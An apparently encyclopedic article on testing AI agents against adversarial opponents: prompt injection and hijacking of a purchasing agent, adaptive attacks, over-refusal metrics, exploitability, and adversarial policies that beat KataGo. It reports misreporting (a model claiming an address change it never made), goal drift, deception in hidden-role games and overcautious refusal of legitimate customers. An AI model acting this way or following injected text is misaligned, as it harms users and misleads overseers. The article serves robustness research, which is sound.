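# Competitive games between AI agents as a test of robustness to manipulation

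## What it means to test an agent by playing against it

A competitive game tests an AI agent (the target) by giving it a task and giving a second player (the opponent) something to gain if the target fails. Security researchers usually call the two defender and attacker, or victim and adversary. The games include Go, price bargaining, contests in which one language model tries to get a password out of another, and hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest and must lie to win. In most of these games, an opponent that fails once can try something else.

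### The agent and its assigned goal

A language model turns text into text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, which are functions that fetch information (e.g. read an email) or have effects in the world (e.g. make a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes a loop run by software around the model, called the harness. At each step, the harness gives the model its task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model either names the next tool to use or ends the task.

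No definition of "agent" is widely accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasises planning, tasks with many steps, and "little to no human oversight". For a test against an opponent, the loop of interaction between the model and its environment matters most, because whatever the opponent writes reaches the model through it.

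Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy a printer cartridge as cheaply as it can, for at most $50. The agent can read sellers' pages, exchange messages with sellers and place an order. Its assigned goal is the whole instruction, including the limit. Developers normally write such a goal into the system prompt, a block of text that the harness puts ahead of everything else. The word "goal" here describes behaviour. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) treats agents as if they had goals because doing so helps to predict what they will do, and makes no claim about their internal states. "Deceive" and "remember" are best read in the same way.

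### Manipulation and honest argument

Some messages should change what the agent does. Suppose it is about to order a $38 cartridge, and a seller points out that this one does not fit the printer, that a $46 one does, and that the manufacturer's compatibility list confirms both facts. The agent should check the list and switch. But if the seller falsely writes, "Your manager approved $70 this morning," the agent should not change what it does in response.

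*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of people in conversation with a chatbot, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting information, and deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, based on whether people are fully aware of the influence and authentically endorse their new beliefs. Awareness and endorsement are hard to apply to software, so a simpler definition will do when the target is itself an agent: manipulation is influence through false or misleading messages or inputs that moves the target away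 from its assigned goal.

In an intermediate case, a seller argues, honestly and correctly, that a $70 cartridge lasts three times as long and would save the office money. The agent still should not buy it, because only the manager may change the limit, but it should pass the offer on. An honest argument can change how an agent pursues its goal, but it does not authorize the agent to exceed its limits.

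Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the ability to tell good influence from bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) traces it to the need to monitor other people's reliability and motives, because the openness that lets us learn from a teacher also exposes us to a swindler. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and stresses that a vigilant listener, unlike a distrustful one, accepts claims that withstand examination.

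An opponent can also manipulate an agent without conversing with it. The seller could hide a line in the product page stating that purchasing agents should treat $70 as the new limit. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat the text as an instruction. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the result "agent hijacking" and explains that it works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into a single input, without clearly separating them.

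### Stored attacks and an opponent that adapts

A static test sends every target the same stored attacks, regardless of how the target responds. For the purchasing agent, the test might be 100 messages from imaginary sellers, each sent in a fresh session. If the agent pays more than $50 in three of those sessions, its attack success rate (ASR) is 3%. Because the next agent receives the same 100 messages, the two scores are easy to compare and the test is easy to repeat.

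An adaptive opponent uses the target's earlier responses or results to choose its next attempt. It might open with the false claim about the manager. The agent declines and explains that it would need a message from the manager's own account, so the opponent forges one. The agent declines again because the order total would exceed $50. The opponent then quotes $49 and, once the agent has agreed, adds $21 for delivery as a separate charge, which the agent pays. The 100 stored messages might not include this trick, which the opponent found by adapting to the two refusals.

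| | Static test | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The same 100 messages as every other agent | Up to 15 messages in a match, each written after the last refusal |
| What the test records | 100 separate outcomes | The whole exchange, and the attempt at which the agent overpaid |
| What the ASR counts | Messages that led to a payment above $50 | Matches that contained such a payment |
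| What a low ASR supports | These messages mostly fail | This opponent, with this many attempts, mostly fails |

The two rates have different units, so comparing them directly is misleading. If each message had an independent 3% chance of success, an opponent that sent 15 randomly chosen messages per match would succeed in about 37% of matches (1 − 0.97¹⁵) without adapting. In practice, attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated each of a set of hijacking attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to nearly 100%. Presumably some attacks almost never succeed, even when repeated many times.

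Measuring what adaptation contributes requires holding the number of attempts fixed while removing the opponent's knowledge of earlier ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did this on three tasks. The opponent won 13 of 36 matches when it knew about its earlier attempts and none of 36 when it didn't, which is a large difference, though from a small sample.

People can also adapt attacks to a specific model. CAISI's staff and British colleagues wrote new attacks against one model, and the strongest had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

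### Three things a game can measure

The result of a game between agents may reflect playing strength, skill at deceiving, or goal retention. For the purchasing agent, playing strength is skill at getting a low price. Goal retention, the only one of the three that measures robustness to manipulation, is the degree to which the target still pursues its assigned goal, within its assigned limits, under pressure from an opponent.

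Suppose two purchasing agents each buy the same 100 items, with a $50 limit on each item, and the agent that pays less for an item wins that comparison. The first agent haggles very well, but sellers can sometimes fool it, so it pays $38 for 90 of the items and $70 for the other ten. The second pays $44 for every item. The first agent wins 90% of the comparisons and pays less on average ($41.20 against $44), but its win rate and average price don't show that it broke its limit ten times.

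Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, they had nine models bargain with one another over real products, gave the buyers fixed budgets, and scored the discount separately from how often buyers exceeded their budgets. OpenAI's o3 bargained best, yet it overspent in 2.73% of cases, against 0.36% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. No buyer overspent when its budget covered the retail price, so a game with only generous budgets would not have revealed the problem. Overspending is also not always a result of manipulation. The sellers were told to maximise profit but were not told to deceive, and Zhu and colleagues attributed such failures partly to weak arithmetic and lapses in following instructions.

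A measure of goal retention therefore needs a comparison with the same agent when it is not under pressure. Arike and colleagues made this comparison for a simulated fund manager whose system prompt sets a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, while news items and emails from stakeholders push it towards profit. They measure what the agent buys and ignore what it says about its aims. If it puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with pressure, its "goal drift" is 0.2. This is close to the inverse of goal retention, but the test is static because agents given the same random seed receive the same messages. A good score can also fail to carry over to other conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under similar fixed pressure, but several of the same models drifted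 when they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted.

Skill at deceiving also needs a score separate from the win count, because a player can win a hidden-role game by lying well, by spotting other players' lies, or by playing against poor players. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, addresses a gap in earlier tests, which recorded wins and eliminations but not which statements were lies or which lies the other players caught. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) scores deception by how hard it is to pick out the secret players from a transcript of the game. Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model tries manipulative tactics separately from how well its influence works, because in their experiments the frequency of attempts did not consistently predict their success.

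Being good at deceiving others also doesn't protect an agent from being deceived. In The Traitors, one of the earlier games discussed in *WOLF*, models lied and were also easy to deceive. For example, a purchasing agent that bluffs convincingly about a rival offer of $35 may still believe a forged email.

Even a clean score for goal retention depends on the particular opponents the agent faced. Game theory offers two concepts for studying how far the score carries over to other opponents: exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain, and Elo ratings, which are scores computed from match results.

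### The choices that define a test

Jain and colleagues ran 315 matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1.0% counting only the opponent's first attempt in each match, and 16.8% counting all 15 permitted attempts. The whole difference comes from the attack budget, meaning the attempts, queries or computing power the opponent may use, and the rate was still rising when the budget ran out. An ASR is therefore close to meaningless unless the budget is reported with it.

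What a game tests also depends on the opponent's objective. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses an opponent that seeks only profit: an automated search tries many versions of its instructions and keeps those that earn the most. Such an opponent will lie if lying is profitable, and otherwise it may just bargain hard. If a seller talks a purchasing agent with a $50 limit up from $40 to $50, the agent has shown less playing strength, but its goal retention is intact. Testing whether the agent keeps to its limit requires an opponent that gains from a payment above $50. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) includes both greedy and adversarial players in its negotiation games, and it helps to distinguish the two when reading any result.

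Tests also differ in what the opponent sees. The search that Wang and colleagues use to improve their opponent receives only the final payoff of each game, while the opponent in *Adaptive Adversaries* sees the target's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback. A seller who knows that the limit is $50 has an advantage over one who has to guess, so anyone reporting a test should state which kind the agent faced.

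One agent may remember more than the other. By default, Jain and colleagues let the opponent remember every attempt while the target starts afresh each time, which is realistic for an agent that opens a new session for each email. When they let the target keep its memory too, without changing the opponent's instructions, the opponent's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% on the three tasks where they tried this.

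Finally, the test needs a way to decide whether the target has failed. This is easy with the purchasing agent, since a program can compare the order total with $50. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation and judge whether the two sides had struck a deal, which is more flexible but adds the judge's own errors. Fixed checks also make errors. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss a secret revealed in the middle of a refusal. When the agent can take actions, the check should examine those actions. Basta and colleagues tested a customer-support agent that was allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. One small model, Ministral 8B, told 20% of verified customers that it had made the change when it had not.

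### Why an agent that refuses everything fails

A purchasing agent that rejects every offer has an attack success rate of zero, but it never buys the cartridge the office needs, so it has not retained its goal in any useful sense. It would score as well as an excellent agent on a test that sends only dishonest offers. A test therefore has to include honest offers and count wrongful refusals against the agent.

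Basta and colleagues borrow a method for this from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of cases in which the agent gives way when it should, and F the share in which it gives way when it should not. Let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

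c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of case apart. The second, c, measures its general tendency to refuse. Suppose one purchasing agent accepts 90% of sound offers and 10% of crooked ones, so its d′ is about 2.6 and its c is 0. Another accepts 10% of sound offers and 2% of crooked ones, so its d′ is about 0.8 and its c is about 1.7. The second agent's attack success rate is a fifth of the first's because it refuses most offers of both kinds, even though it is worse at telling them apart.

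Attempts to make a model resist manipulation can easily make it resist good corrections too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) found this in models trained only to resist persuasion. An instruction can have the same effect. Basta and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to change an answer only for reasons that survived a re-check. When users falsely claimed authority for a wrong answer, the model gave way in 11% of cases, down from 97% without the instruction. When users made the same claim for a right answer, the model corrected itself in 38% of cases, down from 99%.

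Their customer-support test puts the same pressure on the agent in two kinds of case, which differ only in whether the system has verified the customer. Ministral 8B changed an unverified customer's address in 1.3% of conversations, close to the five models that never did so, but it also refused half of the verified customers.

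## What game theory says a match result can prove

Exploitability comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Unlike a match score, it depends only on the target and the rules of the game. Testers can rarely compute it, but its definition determines what they can conclude from a win, a loss or a rating.

### Best responses and exploitability

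In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly at random. Let v(π, σ) be the target's average result when it plays strategy π and the opponent plays strategy σ. The opponent's best response to π is the strategy that leaves the target with the least:

b(π) = argmin_σ v(π, σ)

An optimal player picks the strategy whose worst case is the least bad. The average result that this guarantees is the value of the game:

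v* = max_π min_σ v(π, σ)

The exploitability of π is the gap between that value and what π earns against its best response:

e(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

These definitions follow *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), except that the paper averages the gap over the two players' strategies. If e(π) is zero, no opponent can do better on average against the target than it could against optimal play.

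In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the loser of a round gives the winner 1 point, and no points change hands in a tie. The value of the game is 0, because a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose a target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Target wins | Target loses | Target's average per round |
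|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Random, a third each | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

At least one single move is always a best response to a fixed strategy, so checking the three moves is enough. Paper is the best response here. The target's exploitability is the value of the game minus the target's expected payoff against paper, or 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

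A tester whose pool contains only always-rock, always-scissors and the random player will never see this, because the target breaks even or comes out ahead against all three. Playing a million more rounds would make those averages more precise but would not show how the target does against paper.

The random player can't be exploited, but it is useless as a tester because every strategy breaks even against it, including always-rock. Near-optimal opponents in larger games have a milder form of the same problem. In Leduc poker, a tiny variant that researchers use for experiments, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-optimal program against a highly exploitable one. The near-optimal program won only 30% of what a best response would have won. A strong opponent doesn't necessarily expose weaknesses, so a tester who wants to find them needs an opponent built to look for them.

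### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed search leaves open

Since b(π) is the worst opponent for the target, every other opponent σ does at most as well:

v* − v(π, σ) ≤ e(π)

An opponent's average winnings above the value of the game are therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. This is true however the opponent found its strategy, and whether or not that strategy would work against anyone else. The only complication is luck, since one lost round of rock-paper-scissors proves nothing and an average loss of 0.25 per round takes roughly 40 rounds to distinguish from chance. A single breach is enough to prove that an agent can break a hard limit. If the purchasing agent pays $70 once, more matches are useful only for estimating how often it does so.

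A failed search does not prove that e(π) is low, because the inequality gives no upper bound on it. The best response may be a strategy that the search could not represent, did not try, or would have found with ten times the computing power.

Poker provides unusually clear examples. The two-player, no-limit form of Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response by going through them all. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead uses a search that needs less computation. It uses the target's strategy to estimate which cards the target holds, then looks one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling first tested it on a player that never folds and never raises. A best response to this strategy wins about 50 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The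 search won nothing when it could only fold or call, but it won 49 big blinds per hand when it could also bet the size of the pot or all its chips in the last two of the four betting rounds.

The same thing happened with a serious program that used complete information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. The search lost 0.5 big blinds per hand to this program when restricted to those bet sizes, and a tester who stopped there might have called the program robust. With 56 betting options, the search won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

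Lisý and Bowling's results show that a close match is weak evidence about exploitability. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, along with two older ones, and found that each had an exploitability above 3.18 big blinds per hand. A program that folded every hand would have lost only 0.75. Their search for exploits won less against the third-placed program than against the second-placed one, which had beaten it in the competition. This doesn't establish that the third-placed program was more robust, because both figures are lower bounds and a better search might reverse the order.

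Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-built search with a learned one. Once the target's strategy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) can look for a best response. Against a chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, the learned opponent found a winning strategy when the target had trained for 50,000 steps, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never stumbled on a first win, and so had nothing to learn from. If they are right, the result says as much about the learning method as about the chess program. (The same method did beat a strong Go program.)

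Running the search on targets whose exploitability is already known is a sensible precaution. In a large poker game, the learned opponent won 99% of the possible winnings against a player that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. A tester who knows this has reason to be less confident that a target is robust when the search fails to find a weakness.

Exploitability also fails to measure how hard it is to find a winning strategy. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also reporting how much training an opponent needs before it can win. For an agent under attack, that amounts to reporting the smallest attack budget that defeats it.

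### Games in which both sides can gain, or several can gang up

Most negotiations are not zero-sum. If a printer cartridge costs the seller $30 and is worth $50 to the office, any price in between leaves both better off, and both lose out if the talks fail. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that gains the most also hurts the target the most. In a negotiation like this one, these are different opponents. A spiteful seller rejects every offer so that the office gets no cartridge, while a greedy seller wants the sale.

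Wang and colleagues opted for greed. Their ideal opponent maximises its own expected surplus, s_opp, against a fixed target π:

σ* ∈ argmax_σ E[s_opp(σ, π)]

A negotiation may also lack a single value v* to measure from, because it can have several Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy) that divide the money differently. Wang and colleagues instead compare the opponent's profit with what the same opponent earned before the search improved it. A rise proves that opponents can do better against this target than the first one did, but not that the target lost anything, since an opponent that has only learned to close more deals may earn more for both sides. The target's own surplus therefore needs to be reported separately.

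The usual definition of exploitability can be applied to games with three or more players, but it doesn't account for collusion. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria, describes exploitability as how much players can gain by changing strategy unilaterally, and its test games include one with three players. In a simple example, three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is zero by this definition. If two of them secretly agree to show the same side every time, the third differs from them in half the rounds and loses an average of $1 a round, even though its own play hasn't changed. In Werewolf, where the werewolves play as a team, a test against one deceiver at a time would miss this sort of weakness.

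### Elo ratings and the trouble with cycles

Testers who can't search for a best response often run a tournament and publish ratings. The most common is the Elo rating, which, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out, was made for chess and is now in wide use for language models. *The Token Games* (2026), for instance, uses it to rank language models that duel with puzzles. If E_A and E_B are the ratings of players A and B, then

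P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead is predicted to win about 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. The prediction depends only on the difference between ratings, so *The Token Games* sets one model's rating to 1000 and fits the others around it. In the version familiar to chess players, ratings change after every match. The new rating is the old one plus K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

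Rating each player with a single number, as Elo does, assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the ratings imply that A beats C at 6 to 1. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings can reproduce a full set of win rates only if the odds multiply in this way for every three players. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violates this condition. For example, players who always choose rock, paper or scissors all end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, even though paper wins every time.

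Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs in published results. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one that relied on a "value" network to judge positions and one that relied on a "policy" network to propose moves. The third was an older program called Zen.

| Match | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
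| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program extra numbers to describe cyclic strengths, the predictions became 72%, 98% and 55%.

A cycle can also put the wrong player first in the rankings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a tournament in which the agent with the highest Elo rating beat the fifth-ranked agent in only about 40% of their games.

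It is less clear how often language models form cycles. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cycles in a board game tournament, but the tournament had only three full rounds of matches, so some could easily be due to chance. *Game Arena* (2026) found none among eight models over 31,472 games, yet random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each on average. An apparent cycle in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence of a real one.

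Ratings depend on who enters the tournament, even when the results contain no noise. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. The three deserve equal ratings. If a second copy of C enters, B wins two of its three pairings and A wins only one, so B's rating rises above A's even though no player has changed. A developer could raise a target's rating in the same way, by filling the pool with opponents the target beats.

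Their remedy, Nash averaging, finds a mix of agents that no other agent or mix beats on average, and rates every agent by its results against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most even one. A copied agent shares its weight with the original, so copying doesn't change the ratings. The method assumes a two-player zero-sum contest between mixes. For larger games, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points to correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal. Reweighting can't add an opponent that never entered, so if always-paper is missing from the pool, the target that favors rock will look as safe under Nash averaging as under Elo.

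### Repeated attempts and runs without a failure

An opponent that sends the purchasing agent 15 messages gains from repetition even without adapting. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% over 15 attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. A rising success curve alone is therefore not evidence of adaptation.

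As CAISI's repeated hijacking attacks suggest, the formula overstates the effect of blind repetition when some cases are harder than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one case out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The average chance of success is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 15. If repeated attempts at the same case are independent, the formula applied to the average p gives an upper limit on what blind repetition can achieve, whatever the mix of easy and hard cases. If an opponent clearly exceeds that limit, its later attempts must have been better than its first, as one would expect from learning.

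A target that fails each trial independently with probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. After 100 matches with no failures, the upper bound is 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 matches with no failures.

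Small rates of this kind matter when the opponent can try again. Jain and colleagues saw no first-attempt successes in 315 matches against Claude Opus 4.6, but the true rate could still be nearly 1%. At that rate, an opponent that learned nothing between attempts would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, which is more than the 7.9% they observed.

The rule also assumes that the test would have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A scorer that misses passwords hidden in refusals will record no leaks for a target that leaks them this way.

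The bound also doesn't extend to opponents of a different kind. Suppose the target that favors rock plays 300 matches of 1,000 rounds each against always-scissors and finishes ahead in every one. Under the rule, its chance of losing the next match against always-scissors is at most about 1%, but it would lose practically every match against always-paper.

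## Trained adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Games much larger than rock-paper-scissors can also have strategies that, like always playing paper, beat one particular target and little else. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers trained opponents to find such strategies, first against simulated robots and then against Go programs far stronger than any human.

### Robots that win by lying down

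*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so it could no longer learn, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

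The new blocker never stands up, but lies on the ground in a contorted pose. The runner could easily win, yet it fails to reach the line in 86% of games, compared with 47% against an ordinary blocker.

To find out why the adversarial blocker won, the researchers hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against it, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Hiding the ordinary blocker's position had the opposite effect, raising that blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the runner's losses, since a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games.

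The attack worked less well when the rules gave the opponent less freedom. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses, the trained opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one target fell over trying to tackle it, but against two other targets the kneeling opponent did worse than ordinary opponents.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the blocker that lies down. The runner learned to beat it, but when they repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that beat the retrained runner by physically interfering with it.

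All these robots were clumsy by human standards, so perhaps only weak agents have such weaknesses. Go offered a way to check.

### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Given a position, KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo usually searches through possible continuations before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

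The adversary began as a network with random settings and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To look ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program trained by self-play instead assumes that its opponent will reply as it would itself, which would have been badly wrong here.

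The researchers started the opponent against an early, weaker version of KataGo so that it would have some early wins to learn from. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions with more search. The opponent had what researchers call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

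The first trained adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still kept KataGo's largest area from counting under the strict rules that computers use. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

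The researchers repeated the training against the patched program. The new opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo had 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not caused the weakness. Training the new opponent took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), which the researchers estimated at 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. The share is about 10% under a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

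The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. A tester who judged opponents by general playing strength would have rejected the adversary, but its wins against KataGo are still a valid lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### The cyclic attack

Connected stones of one colour in Go form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A large group can therefore die all at once if it runs out of empty points. The attack uses this rule in a way that a beginner can follow:

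1. The opponent places a small group of stones that has poor prospects of surviving.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The opponent builds a wall around the outside of the ring, so that its stones are now on both sides.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The opponent fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes all of its stones, which usually decides the game.

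KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. To look for the cause, Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared the network's internal processing of two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The processing was fairly similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th, which locates the problem but doesn't explain how it arose.

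One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. He understood the attack well enough to adapt it to a new program, but the adversary could not do this without more training. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, because it kept predicting KataGo's replies.

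KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the weakness before, though an amateur who was told about it could easily have done so.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the same opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

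In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after it had run for longer. Retuning the old opponent brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence had. The paper's introduction does not give the search setting for the 92%. Against the May 2024 network, a retuned opponent won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, using a longer and bigger ring than before.

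They also found an attack that uses no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could capture one back. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a blog post about the project, explains that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The opponent uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The "gift attack" still won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play.

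A small, fixed collection of positions might be too narrow, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then the opponent against the improved KataGo. Games against the opponent made up 18% of KataGo's training in each round, and the rest were self-play games, to preserve its general skill. KataGo quickly learned to beat each opponent more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and kept beating the opponents from earlier rounds.

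The researchers then trained a new opponent against the final KataGo, starting from an early version of the original opponent that had not yet discovered rings. The new opponent had never played against any of the intermediate KataGos. Using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, it found another version of the ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the rings it had seen rather than the general danger of being surrounded from both sides. To a human, the versions differ only slightly, and all are about equally easy to stop.

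The defence also made KataGo weaker. The undefended 2022 network beat the final defended one in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits. The search for attacks used 18 times as much compute as the training to resist them, which limits how many kinds of attack such a defence can cover.

The remaining defence used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer program from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retuned opponent beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings, and the original opponent won 2.5% at 512 visits.

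The attack on the transformer used a lot of compute relative to the target's training, because the transformer had received so little. Retuning took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the target, and including the compute for the original opponent brings the total to 467% of the target's. The result is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but a poor guide to how much compute an attacker would need to beat a fully trained transformer. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. Both players in self-play have the same habits, so the program has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

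A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better, though in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 720 games from 24 openings in which a ring was already forming. The original cyclic opponent succeeded in 23.91% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one of the same depth. They did not retrain the opponent to attack the mixed network. KataGo's developers had also reduced this opponent's win rate, to nearly zero, but retraining the opponent reversed most of that improvement.

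### How far extra search helped

More search made every one of these targets harder to beat, though by very different amounts.

| Target | Opponent | Opponent's win rate with less search by the target | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic opponent | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
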